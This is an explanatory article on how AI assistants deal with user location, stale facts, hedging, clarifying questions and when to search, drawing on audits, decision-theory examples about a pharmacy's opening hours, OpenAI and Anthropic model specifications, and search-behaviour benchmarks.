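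ChatGPT used the user's location less often when the question only implied a place. With a declared city, it included the place in every search for near-me questions, but in only 48% of searches for place-dependent questions. For American cities, 79% of its near-me answers cited a source whose web address named the city or state, compared with 22% of its place-dependent answers. Some place-dependent questions may have good national sources, but others, like the one about sales tax, need a local source.

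In their audit, Chen and Koudas recorded which websites the assistants cited but did not check whether the answers were right. They also tested small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, through developer APIs. On a sample of 60 questions, the full-size GPT-5.4 followed the declared city at least as closely as the mini version, but they did no such check for Gemini.

The finding that ChatGPT ignores the IP address may hold only for the developer interface, since the consumer app may use it. In the developer interface, the address usually belongs to a company's server, and ignoring it is an advantage if that server is far from the user. A British company that runs a Gemini-based assistant on an American server could easily give its customers in Leeds American answers, even if it declares their location correctly.

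### Evidence from the wrong place

When a user in Boise, Idaho, asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT cited Oregon State University. Advice from a neighboring state may be good enough for tomatoes, but it would be wrong for sales tax, because Idaho has one and Oregon does not. Ordinary retrieval has trouble with this distinction because it selects passages that resemble the question, and pages about taxes in two states closely resemble each other.

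*GeoRisk-RAG* (Ravi, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system for wildfire questions that checks whether each passage applies to the place in the question. Towns in the same state can have different rules. In Oregon, Ashland bans planting highly flammable trees and shrubs within 30 feet of a building, but Bend does not.

The system picks out the place names in the question and in each passage, and matches them to entries in Wikidata. Wikidata records which places contain which others, so each place has a chain of larger places above it, such as Osage County, Oklahoma, United States. To compare two places, the system climbs both chains until they meet and adds up the steps:

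distance = steps up from the question's place + steps up from the passage's place

The system ranks passages by distance, breaks ties by similarity to the question, and keeps the top six. It then answers if the two places are the same, answers with a warning if one contains the other, and abstains otherwise.

Suppose someone asks how to prepare for the fire season in Osage County, Oklahoma. Leaving out any regional layers in Wikidata, the rule gives:

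| Passage about | Steps from question | Steps from passage | Distance | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osage County | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| Oklahoma | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answer with a warning |
| United States | 2 | 0 | 2 | Answer with a warning |
| Tulsa County, Oklahoma | 1 | 1 | 2 | Abstain |

If the best passage is Oklahoma's guidance, the system can pass it on and explain that it found nothing specific to Osage County. Passages about the United States and Tulsa County are equally distant from Osage County, but only the national advice covers it. In a real test case, the system had nothing about early wildfire detection in Albuquerque, so it used a passage about New Mexico and added a warning. The four competing methods all declined to answer.

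Knowing which places contain which doesn't tell an assistant which level of government makes a rule. If an assistant gives a shopper in Osage County only Oklahoma's state sales tax rate, a warning is useful because counties and cities add their own taxes. But the state sets the minimum driving age for every county, so a warning that the age may vary locally would only create doubt.

The rule also depends on identifying the right place. Oklahoma, Kansas and Missouri each have an Osage County. If neither the question nor the surrounding text makes clear which one the user means, the system picks Oklahoma's, which has the most people. That is another silent assumption, and Ravi and colleagues suggest that a working version would offer the user the possible places instead.

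The test of the system used 449 questions from government web pages, about half of which have answers that depend on location. An AI judge counted a reply as falsely confident if it relied on passages that did not fit the place or the topic and gave no warning. On the location-dependent questions, the system gave falsely confident replies 0.9% of the time (about two questions), compared with 9.0% (about 20) for standard retrieval with a step to rerank the passages.

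A much simpler method, exact matching on the place name, had a rate of 0.023, or about five questions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking the place at all. The hierarchy has a clearer advantage in correctness, with 76% of its answers right compared to 62% for exact matching, which can't use Oklahoma's guidance for a question about Osage County. The competing methods almost never gave warnings, so some of the difference in false confidence may come from having a warning rule.

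An assistant that abstains whenever its evidence comes from a different place withholds many correct answers. With standard retrieval, 69% of answers were correct when the passages were about a different place and 68% when they were about the right one, probably because much wildfire advice is the same everywhere. It would be better to abstain only when the answer is likely to differ between the two places.

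### Asking for the place or stating an assumption

An assistant that doesn't know where the user is can ask, or it can assume a location and tell the user which. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), warn that trivial questions may waste the user's time and that it may be better to make an assumption the user can correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a calculation that compares the value of asking with the value of acting at once, including the chance that the user will correct a mistake afterwards.

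Suppose 100 people ask for the voting age and 90 of them are in the United States. Asking everyone for their country adds 100 turns, while replying "In the United States, it's 18" adds at most ten, since only the people elsewhere would need to write back. But some of those ten may overlook "In the United States" and leave with an answer for the wrong country.

A mistake about tax could cost the user money. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report that accountants in Canada were correcting AI tax advice that had applied American rules to their clients. Wang and Suresh recommend that the assistant ask for the user's location when a question depends on local institutions, or give a short warning about the scope of the answer. If the assistant assumes a country, they want it to say so at the beginning, so that the user sees it before acting on the answer.

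If an assistant doesn't know where the user is, it has to ask before recommending a nearby plumber, because no assumption would help. Someone who needs the emergency number may not have time for a question, so a short list of numbers by country is safer. A list wouldn't work for sales tax, which can vary from town to town.

If the assistant does ask, it should ask for enough detail. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that a model also has to find a helpful question and make good use of the reply. "Which country are you in?" is a poor question to ask when the user wants to know about sales tax, because an American user will then have to answer a second question about their town.

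Asking users questions may also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Some answers broke a requirement clearly stated in the task, such as a deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and spent less time reading. They were more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked about.

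None of the questions in that experiment were about the user's location. The answers also reflected the preferences people had just given, so the questions alone may not explain the effect. Still, someone who types "Boise" might assume that the whole reply applies to Boise, so an assistant that has asked for the place should still say which place its source covers.

Location is also personal information, and an assistant can answer most questions without knowing it precisely. A country is enough for the voting age and a state for the minimum driving age, while finding the nearest pharmacy takes a neighborhood or a postcode. An assistant can ask for the largest area that settles the answer. Estimating the location from the user's IP address avoids a follow-up question, but the user may not know the assistant has done it. The assistant can disclose the estimate by beginning its reply with "Assuming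 you're in Leeds", which also lets the user correct a wrong location.

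## Choosing between answering, hedging, asking and deferring to a live source

An assistant that has worked out which pharmacy the user means still has to decide whether its information is good enough to act on. A 63% chance of being right is enough for someone who will walk past the pharmacy anyway, but far too low for someone who has run out of insulin. The best reply depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how much effort it would take to check.

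### When a check is worth making

Engineers faced a version of this problem with machines that read printed characters. A machine could guess at a smudged letter, or it could reject the letter and leave it to a person. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out the rule with the lowest expected cost. If a right answer costs nothing, the machine should reject whenever the chance that its best guess is right falls below

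1 − (cost of rejecting ÷ cost of an error)

Deferring to a live source is more useful than just saying "I don't know". It is the assistant's equivalent of rejecting a letter, which meant handing the letter to someone who could settle the matter.

In the pharmacy example, let a wasted trip cost the user 30 minutes and a phone call 2 minutes, and let *p* be the chance that the pharmacy is open. A user who goes straight there loses (1 − *p*) × 30 minutes on average. A user who phones first loses 2 minutes and never makes a wasted trip. Phoning is better when

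(1 − *p*) × 30 > 2, which means *p* < 1 − 2/30 ≈ 0.93

This is Chow's rule with a phone call as the penalty for rejecting. The table applies it to the ten-month-old memory from the earlier example, which had a 0.63 chance of being right, and to a current listing that shows the pharmacy as open, which has a 0.97 chance. It also covers an urgent prescription, where a wasted trip counts as 300 minutes lost, perhaps because every other pharmacy nearby will have closed by then.

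| Basis for the answer | Chance open | Average loss if the user just goes | Same, urgent prescription | Loss if the user phones first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.63 | 11.1 minutes | 111 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Current listing | 0.97 | 0.9 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

On an ordinary errand, the user should phone first if the assistant has only its memory, but can go without phoning if the assistant has found the listing. The urgent prescription raises the threshold to 1 − 2/300, or about 0.993, which the listing doesn't meet, so the user should still phone. Finding the listing helps because it probably includes the phone number.

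If the chance that a place is open is 0.90, nine out of ten calls made under the rule will only confirm what the assistant told the user. The calls save time overall, even if they can feel like a waste, because ten of them take 20 minutes and save one 30-minute trip.

The calculation so far assumes that the user will go unless someone tells them the pharmacy is closed. They could also stay at home, but they would then miss the errand if the pharmacy is open. If missing it is as bad as losing 60 minutes, staying at home has an expected loss of *p* × 60 minutes. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected loss from the best choice without it minus the expected loss with it. For a reliable answer about the pharmacy, that is the smaller of (1 − *p*) × 30 and *p* × 60 minutes. It is 11.1 minutes when *p* is 0.63, peaks at 20 minutes when *p* is one third, and drops below the time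 a phone call takes when *p* is above 0.93 or below 0.03.

So when an assistant remembers that a place is closed, that often needs checking too. A user who is wrongly told that a place is closed may stay at home and never discover the mistake. A developer who relies on complaints to find errors will therefore hear mostly from users who were told a place was open and found it closed.

### What the calculation assumes

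The 0.63 in the table is the chance that the remembered hours still apply, which is lower than the chance that the pharmacy is open, because a pharmacy that now closes at 5:30 instead of 6 is still open at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. If a pharmacy whose hours have changed still has a better than 82% chance of being open at the time in question, the overall chance rises above 0.93 and the user can skip the call. That is plausible in the middle of a weekday afternoon but not at ten to six. An assistant with access to the time can therefore recommend fewer checks.

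The rule also needs an accurate value for *p*. The model in the earlier example was still 95% confident in opening hours that had only a 63% chance of being right. Since 0.95 is just above the threshold, an assistant that applied Chow's rule to that figure would send the user out without a call, and the user would lose 11.1 minutes on average instead of 2. The assistant has to adjust its confidence for the age of the information before using the rule.

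Checks can also fail. If half of the calls go unanswered and the user then sets off anyway, the threshold falls to 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87. The true threshold is lower still, because a call saves a trip only if a closed pharmacy answers it, and a closed pharmacy is less likely to pick up. A check is also useless to a user who won't act on the result. For someone who passes the pharmacy on the way home, a wasted visit takes perhaps a minute, which is less time than the call.

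The assistant often doesn't know how urgent the errand is, which matters at 0.97 because an ordinary user should go and an urgent one should phone. If one in ten users has an urgent prescription, persuading all ten to phone adds 1.1 minutes for each of the nine ordinary users and saves the urgent one 7 minutes, for a net loss of 2.9 minutes. Saying "It's listed as open until 6, but phone first if it's urgent" saves the same 7 minutes while barely delaying the others.

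### Who does the checking

An assistant that only hedges, for example by saying a pharmacy is "probably" open, leaves the user to check. A user who doesn't check loses as much time on average as one who was told "yes", because the hedge doesn't make the pharmacy any more likely to be open. The user may also be unable to check, for example because they are driving or don't have the number.

The next table compares five replies to an ordinary user. The first four rely on the 0.63 memory, and the last relies on a lookup, which takes 10 seconds and finds the 0.97 listing. A call takes 2 minutes if the reply includes the phone number and 5 minutes if the user has to find it. Users who don't phone go to the pharmacy. The shares of users who phone are invented, to show how the result depends on them.

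| Reply | Share who phone | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "yes" | 0% | 11.1 minutes |
| Bare hedge ("Probably, but my information may be old") | 30% | 9.3 minutes |
| Hedge with the phone number | 70% | 4.7 minutes |
| Phone number with no answer | 90% | 2.9 minutes |
| Lookup, then an answer | 0% | 1.1 minutes |

The bare hedge is only slightly better than the plain "yes". Adding the phone number helps because it makes checking quicker and, on these assumptions, more common. Giving the number without an answer does better still, but only because we assume more people will phone if they don't have an answer. If 70% phoned in both cases, the two replies would do equally well.

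Withholding the answer looks much worse when the assistant has good information. If the answer has a 0.97 probability of being correct, a user who gets it plainly loses 0.9 minutes on average. If the assistant gives only a phone number and 90% of users call it, the average loss is 1.9 minutes.

A hedge can help a user who can't check the answer but has a safe alternative. Suppose a supermarket pharmacy five minutes farther away is certain to be open. A user who knows that the Mill Street pharmacy is only "probably" open can go to the supermarket and lose 5 minutes instead of an average of 11.1. A hedge is more useful if it also mentions the alternative.

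An assistant can also check with the user by asking a question. If it is 80% sure which Mill Street the user means, and its listing has a 0.97 chance of being right for that pharmacy, the answer has about a 0.78 chance of being right overall, counting any answer about the wrong pharmacy as wrong. Asking for the town takes the user a few seconds of typing, but it raises the chance to 0.97 and saves 5.8 minutes on average. But the user can't tell the assistant whether its memory is out of date. With memory alone, the same question raises the chance only from 0.50 to 0.63, and the user still needs to phone. An assistant with no search tool should therefore ask for the town only if it can do something useful with the reply, such as give the right phone number.

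### Four policies and a hard case for each

Developers usually write rules for whole classes of questions, because the consequences of each one are hard to know. One such rule is that the assistant should always look up time-sensitive and local facts. A search takes seconds, and if it reliably showed whether a place was open, a ten-second lookup would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the place being open was below 0.994. The rule also doesn't require the model to know which of its answers are out of date, which its ordinary confidence hardly indicates. However, models may not search when they should. The rule also doesn't help an assistant without a search tool, which still has to choose between giving an old answer and giving none.

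Another approach is to give the best estimate with its date, as in "As of May, it closed at 6 on weekdays." This works without any tools, and the statement stays true even if the hours change. It also leaves the decision to the user, who knows how urgent the errand is and may have seen newer hours posted. The approach works badly for prices behind a paywall or customer login. A search can't reach the current price, and in the earlier example a ten-month-old price had only an 8% chance of still being right. Even with an honest date attached, the user may budget around the old number. It would be safer to give a rough range and name someone who can provide a quote.

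The assistant could instead always refer the user to whoever is responsible for the fact. The pharmacy knows about a change before any website does. The case for referral is even stronger for voting, because a voter sent to the wrong place may lose the chance to vote, which matters more than any time saved. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's election safeguards. In its analysis of 250,000 conversations, only about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, so a strict rule for this topic inconveniences few users. Referral fails for a rural shop that has no website and seldom answers its phone, because the user can only check the hours by making the drive they hoped to avoid. The best available answer is then the hours the assistant remembers, with a warning that they may have changed.

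The last policy is never to burden users with routine caveats. A warning on every reply doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. It can also waste time, because an ordinary user who is told to phone to confirm a listing the assistant is 97% confident in loses more time than they save. A short caveat is justified even at 99% confidence when a mistake would be serious enough, such as sending someone at midnight to an emergency department that has stopped admitting patients at night. The assistant should give the local emergency number without a caveat or a search, because the number hardly ever changes and the user needs it at once.

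No policy works in every case, but their drawbacks suggest an order of preference. An assistant with a search tool should look the fact up, and also recommend a phone call if a mistake would cause significant problems. Without search, it should give the remembered answer with its date and a way to check it, if the answer still has a fair chance of being right. If the answer is probably wrong, or a mistake could do serious harm, the assistant should name the source to check and leave out its guess. If no source is available, even a weak estimate may be worth giving when the user can prepare for it to be wrong.

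### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 gave a rule of thumb that models should communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This is close to the value of information, which is zero if the user would do the same thing anyway. Models were to take into account how uncertain they were and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The document listed outdated information as one of five causes of uncertainty.

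The same version ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. To get thresholds, one has to put numbers on the outcomes, for example:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 |
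| Hedged wrong answer | −1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 |

With these point values, a hedged answer is better than no answer if its chance of being right is above 0.56, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one if that chance is above 0.83. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 2, the ranking stays the same but the second threshold rises to 0.98. Two developers could therefore follow the same ranking and build assistants that hedge at very different rates.

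The ranking also has no separate place for a referral. "No answer" could mean saying "I don't know" or giving the pharmacy's phone number, which is much more useful. A hedged wrong answer may do little harm if it includes the number and the user calls, since the user then loses only 2 minutes.

OpenAI's examples gave more specific guidance. If a user asked for the population of Paraguay, the model was supposed to search the web and give a dated estimate, in this case 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025. OpenAI counted it as a violation to give the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as the current population, because that knowledge was probably out of date. But the estimate is 14% higher than the census figure, and a country's population is very unlikely to grow that much in under three years without some upheaval. So most of the gap probably comes from how the two numbers were produced. The example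 is right to favor a search, but a newer number isn't always better, so a good reply would give both.

Sometimes OpenAI preferred a referral with no guess. In one example, a user asked for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", which meant the string of characters that a program computes from that word. OpenAI's recommended reply was that the model wasn't sure and that the user should run a dedicated tool. OpenAI treated a wrong guess as a violation even if it was hedged. This makes sense for a hash, because a slightly wrong one is useless, whereas a closing time that is off by half an hour can still help someone who plans to arrive at noon.

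When information was missing, the model was supposed to check the context and trusted outside sources first, and to ask the user only if those didn't resolve the uncertainty. Asked about popular colleges in "Rochester", it was supposed to list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user might mean another Rochester. Asking which one the user meant was a violation. Asked for the roster of "the Giants", it was supposed to ask which team the user meant or cover them all, unless it already had information that the user was a San Francisco fan. This difference is reasonable because a list of colleges in the wrong city is easy to spot and Rochester, New York, is a good first guess, whereas a user asking about "the Giants" could plausibly mean any of three professional teams in two sports.

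OpenAI marked the San Francisco reply, a roster "as of August 2023", as acceptable. Rosters change much faster than populations, so a model that learned from both examples would get inconsistent guidance about when to search. OpenAI wrote the roster example to illustrate ambiguity, which may be why it didn't address the age of the information.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The new version is organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

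*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for IT teams, describes a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec. Under this section, the model should weigh the usefulness of a remembered detail against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misread it, and shouldn't use a detail "merely because it is available". If a case is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an assistant that follows this rule wouldn't silently assume that a user is in Leeds because they mentioned Leeds in a chat last March.

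One of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who covers AI, compares the new version with the old one line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The bill example seems to have this problem, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would ask. A better test would be how to answer from a listing that is 97% reliable when the user may or may not be in a hurry.

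These documents describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Before that update, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests cover everything in the Spec, including personality and tone, so a model could do well overall and still give outdated closing times without a hedge.

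### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic relies more on general character and less on ranked outcomes. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values the company wants its general-access models to have. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the constitution's standards of honesty. A calibrated assistant would be less confident in a shop's closing time as the information got older, even without a specific rule about shops.

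The constitution also supports the case against routine caveats. *Claude's Constitution*, an outside summary with the same title, quotes Anthropic as saying that the risks of Claude being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" are just as real as the risks of it being harmful or dishonest. The Decoder, a news site, quotes another passage, on treating users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". For the pharmacy question, these passages favor giving an estimate with its date over withholding it, because the user can usually judge better how much a wasted trip matters.

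Anthropic leaves some details to more specific guidelines. *Claude's new constitution* explains that these often contain knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. Claude should prioritize them over general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution. This allows strict rules on topics where mistakes have serious consequences.

The 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 allows Claude to name the holder of an office from memory, with a warning, but not to give a dose of children's medicine that way. The rules differ because a wrong dose can injure a child before anyone notices, while a wrong name is usually a minor embarrassment and easy to correct. Anthropic doesn't apply this prompt to its API, so a pharmacy chain that uses the API to build its own assistant on Claude has to decide which questions need the stricter rule.

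## How assistants decide when to search

An assistant with a search tool can look up whether the pharmacy on Mill Street is open, but only if its model starts a search. How often that happens depends on the assistant's instructions and, in the tests so far, even more on which model it uses. The wording of the question also matters, and a question as short as "Is it open?" gives the model little information.

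### How a search starts

The application sends the model the user's question and a description of the search tool, including the input it takes. The system prompt may add rules on when to search. The model then writes either an answer or a search call, which is a short piece of structured text containing a query such as "Mill Street pharmacy Norwich opening hours". Software outside the model runs the query and adds the results to the conversation, and the model then answers or searches again.

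The model makes this choice the same way it writes everything else, by producing text that its training and instructions make likely. This process doesn't compare the closing time the model learned in training with the current one. If the model starts its reply with "Yes, it's open until 6", it doesn't search.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks a good decision about whether to search into need, utility and affordability. A search is needed if the model can't answer well enough alone, useful if it improves the answer, and affordable if the improvement is worth the cost. A search can be needed but not useful, as when a user asks for the current hours of a rural shop that has no website.

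To measure utility, the researchers had each model answer every question once without searching and once with a compulsory search, then subtracted the first score from the second. They then let the model choose whether to search. The table shows results for four of the seven models on 500 requests to describe people, places and other things mentioned in real chats. The last column uses the better of the two scores for each question, which is what a model would score if it always made the right choice about searching.

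| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself (share searched) | Perfect hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

One of these models never searched and another always did, so neither searched selectively. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as would have been best in hindsight, but searching did not improve its results, which suggests that it often searched on the wrong questions. However, the hindsight score is too high because GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts. Taking the better of two answers would raise the score even if searching made no difference.

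Searching can also do harm. When gpt-oss-120b already had a good answer, a forced search made the answer worse 32% of the time. When the model didn't have a good answer, a search improved it 44% of the time.

### The model's own tendency and its instructions

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants searched most often on topics such as travel, weather, shopping and events, and least often on topics such as programming and mathematics. So in everyday use, assistants' searches tend to be for time-sensitive and local questions.

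Assistants are hard to compare using donated chats because people ask different assistants different things. The researchers therefore sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their developer APIs. ChatGPT had searched for half of these prompts when users originally sent them. An AI judge scored the factual accuracy of the replies from 1 to 5. When a model searched for a prompt, the researchers also had it answer with search switched off.

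| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factual accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

The scores show that searching more often doesn't guarantee better answers. Search improved accuracy for three of the models but not for Claude, whose answers became more complete (from 3.30 to 3.47) but less relevant (from 3.85 to 3.72). GPT-5.3-chat searched mainly when its unaided answers were poor, so each search had more room to improve them. The scores can't be used to rank the models, because each row covers a different set of prompts.

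Claude's small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that searching did harm. Three people scored 30 of the replies for accuracy. Their scores were usually within a point of each other, but by a stricter measure their agreement was barely better than chance.

GPT-5.3-chat's answers to the 860 prompts on which it didn't search scored higher, at 3.97. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognizing when they can do without a search. But those prompts may just have been easier. The researchers didn't test whether a search would have improved the answers, so the study doesn't show how many necessary searches GPT-5.3-chat missed.

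To separate a model's tendency to search from its instructions, the researchers extracted the rules about searching from unofficial copies of the system prompts for three OpenAI models. They then gave each model each set of rules. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led each model to search.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's rules | GPT-4.1-mini's rules | o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
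| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

When o4-mini was given GPT-5.3-chat's rules, it made about a quarter fewer searches. But GPT-5.3-chat made only 29 more searches when given o4-mini's rules, which include the instruction to "err on the side of over-browsing". Under those rules, o4-mini searched on 465 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat did. So a developer who switches models can't expect an old system prompt to produce the same number of searches.

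The experiment may understate what instructions can do, because all three sets of rules already call for a search when information may be out of date. A blunt rule such as "always search before stating opening hours" might have a larger effect. GPT-5.3-chat's rules list operating hours among the reasons to search, but the totals don't show how often the model searched when a prompt asked about hours.

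### Words that trigger a search

o4-mini's rules also tell it that it should probably search if the user asks for the "latest" anything. Such words make a search more likely even for models with other instructions, according to a test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*

The researchers wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of language models. Half were about facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believed were after the training cutoffs of the five models they tested. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were textbook questions, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer". A model with a search tool should search for answers to the news questions and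 answer the textbook questions from memory.

The researchers gave each model two scores, both of which run from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions:

NAS = (searched and answered correctly − failed to search) ÷ all news questions

The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the textbook questions:

KIS = (answered correctly from memory − searched or abstained) ÷ all textbook questions

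Suppose a model gets ten news questions. It searches and answers seven correctly, searches and answers one incorrectly, and answers two incorrectly without searching. Its NAS is (7 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5, because the wrong answer after a search neither adds nor subtracts a point. If the model then answers eight of ten textbook questions correctly from memory and searches needlessly on the other two, its KIS is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. An AI judge also checks the model's stated reason for each correct answer. A correct textbook answer from memory earns no credit if the judge rejects the reason, and a correct news answer without a search counts as a failure to search only if the judge rejects the reason.

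| Model | Searched, news questions | Searched, textbook questions | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

When Mistral Small searched, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "Not enough information" 90 times. A user would see this as the assistant saying it doesn't know something it could have looked up. A slightly older Mistral Small was the model that never searched in the test by Wu and colleagues, so this tendency not to search probably isn't specific to one experiment.

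The wording of the questions partly explains the other two models' high scores. About 58% of the news questions contained a year from 2024 to 2029 or a word such as "November", "recent", "latest", "current" or "today", compared with only one of the 200 textbook questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found a clear difference in results between the news questions with these cues and those without.

| Model | Searched, with cue | Searched, without cue | NAS, with cue | NAS, without cue |
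|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

The NAS falls further than the search rate partly because one missed search can count twice, by removing a success and adding a failure. The two groups of questions may also differ in ways other than the cue, since the researchers didn't write the same question with and without one. But their list of cues was incomplete. A question about when a company's share price peaked "in the past year" counted as having no cue, so a cleaner comparison might show a larger effect.

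The study reports other flaws. Four of the models were told to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini was not. That instruction can't fully explain Mistral Small's low search rate, because Grok 4 Fast also received it and searched on 90% of the news questions. The indicator for whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched was always on, so that model's results are unusable, and the researchers couldn't verify Claude 3.5 Haiku's indicator. Some questions referred to "the article" without naming it, so no search could identify it. The models are also at least a year old, and each answered every question only once.

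### What this means for "Is it open?"

"Is the pharmacy on Mill Street open?" contains none of the listed cues, even with "now" added. If GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast treated it like the other questions without a cue, they would fail to search about one time in five.

Assistants may search more or less often for opening hours than they did for the news questions. The news questions covered events that were probably not in the models' training data, whereas a model may have learned a pharmacy's hours in training and answer without checking them. But a search may also be more likely, because a question about whether a shop is open is clearly about the present and a system prompt can specifically mention opening hours. A developer can test this by asking about the same shops with and without words such as "today" and comparing how often the assistant searches.

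Assistants don't always search, even when a question clearly asks for current information. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports tests from August 2026 in which four models answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The questions used the present tense and phrases such as "currently" or "as of now". GPT-5 mini searched on 87.5% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of the four, at 93.9%. Every answer a model gave without searching was wrong.

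The same models also searched on 77% to 87% of 783 questions about facts that were fixed before their cutoffs, such as who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. GPT-5 mini searched on 78% of these, although it had searched on only 1% of the textbook questions in the other test. The dates in the questions may have triggered the searches, or the obscurity of the facts may have. Without search it got only 52% right, so many of the searches were worthwhile. But its search rate was only about ten percentage points higher for facts that had changed than for facts that couldn't change. It seems to detect obscure facts much better than facts that may have expired.

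Models seem to detect when they lack the current time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested date-dependent requests made when a user returned to an earlier conversation. Models used a clock tool in 93.5% of replies when the prompt left out the date and in 17.9% when it included it. This is sensible, but a clock supplies only one of the facts needed to tell whether a shop is open.

Search results can also go out of date during a long conversation. If an assistant finds at noon that a shop has an item in stock and the user asks again at five, the earlier result is still in the conversation but may no longer be right. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes TicToc, a test of such cases. The last question never contains a hint such as "try again now", so the model has to consider how much time has passed. The test penalizes models both for relying on an old result and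 for repeating a lookup when too little time has passed for the answer to change.

### Searching too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies searches that don't improve the reply, either because the model already knows the answer or because the question has none. The researchers assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions ask about the unknown future, some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers counted asking for clarification as abstaining. The table gives averages for nine models.

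| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstention on all unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Abstention on questions with missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search made the models better at answering, but it also made them abstain less often. Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight fell by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. When questions lacked context, the bigger problem was that most models rarely asked for it, even without a search tool.

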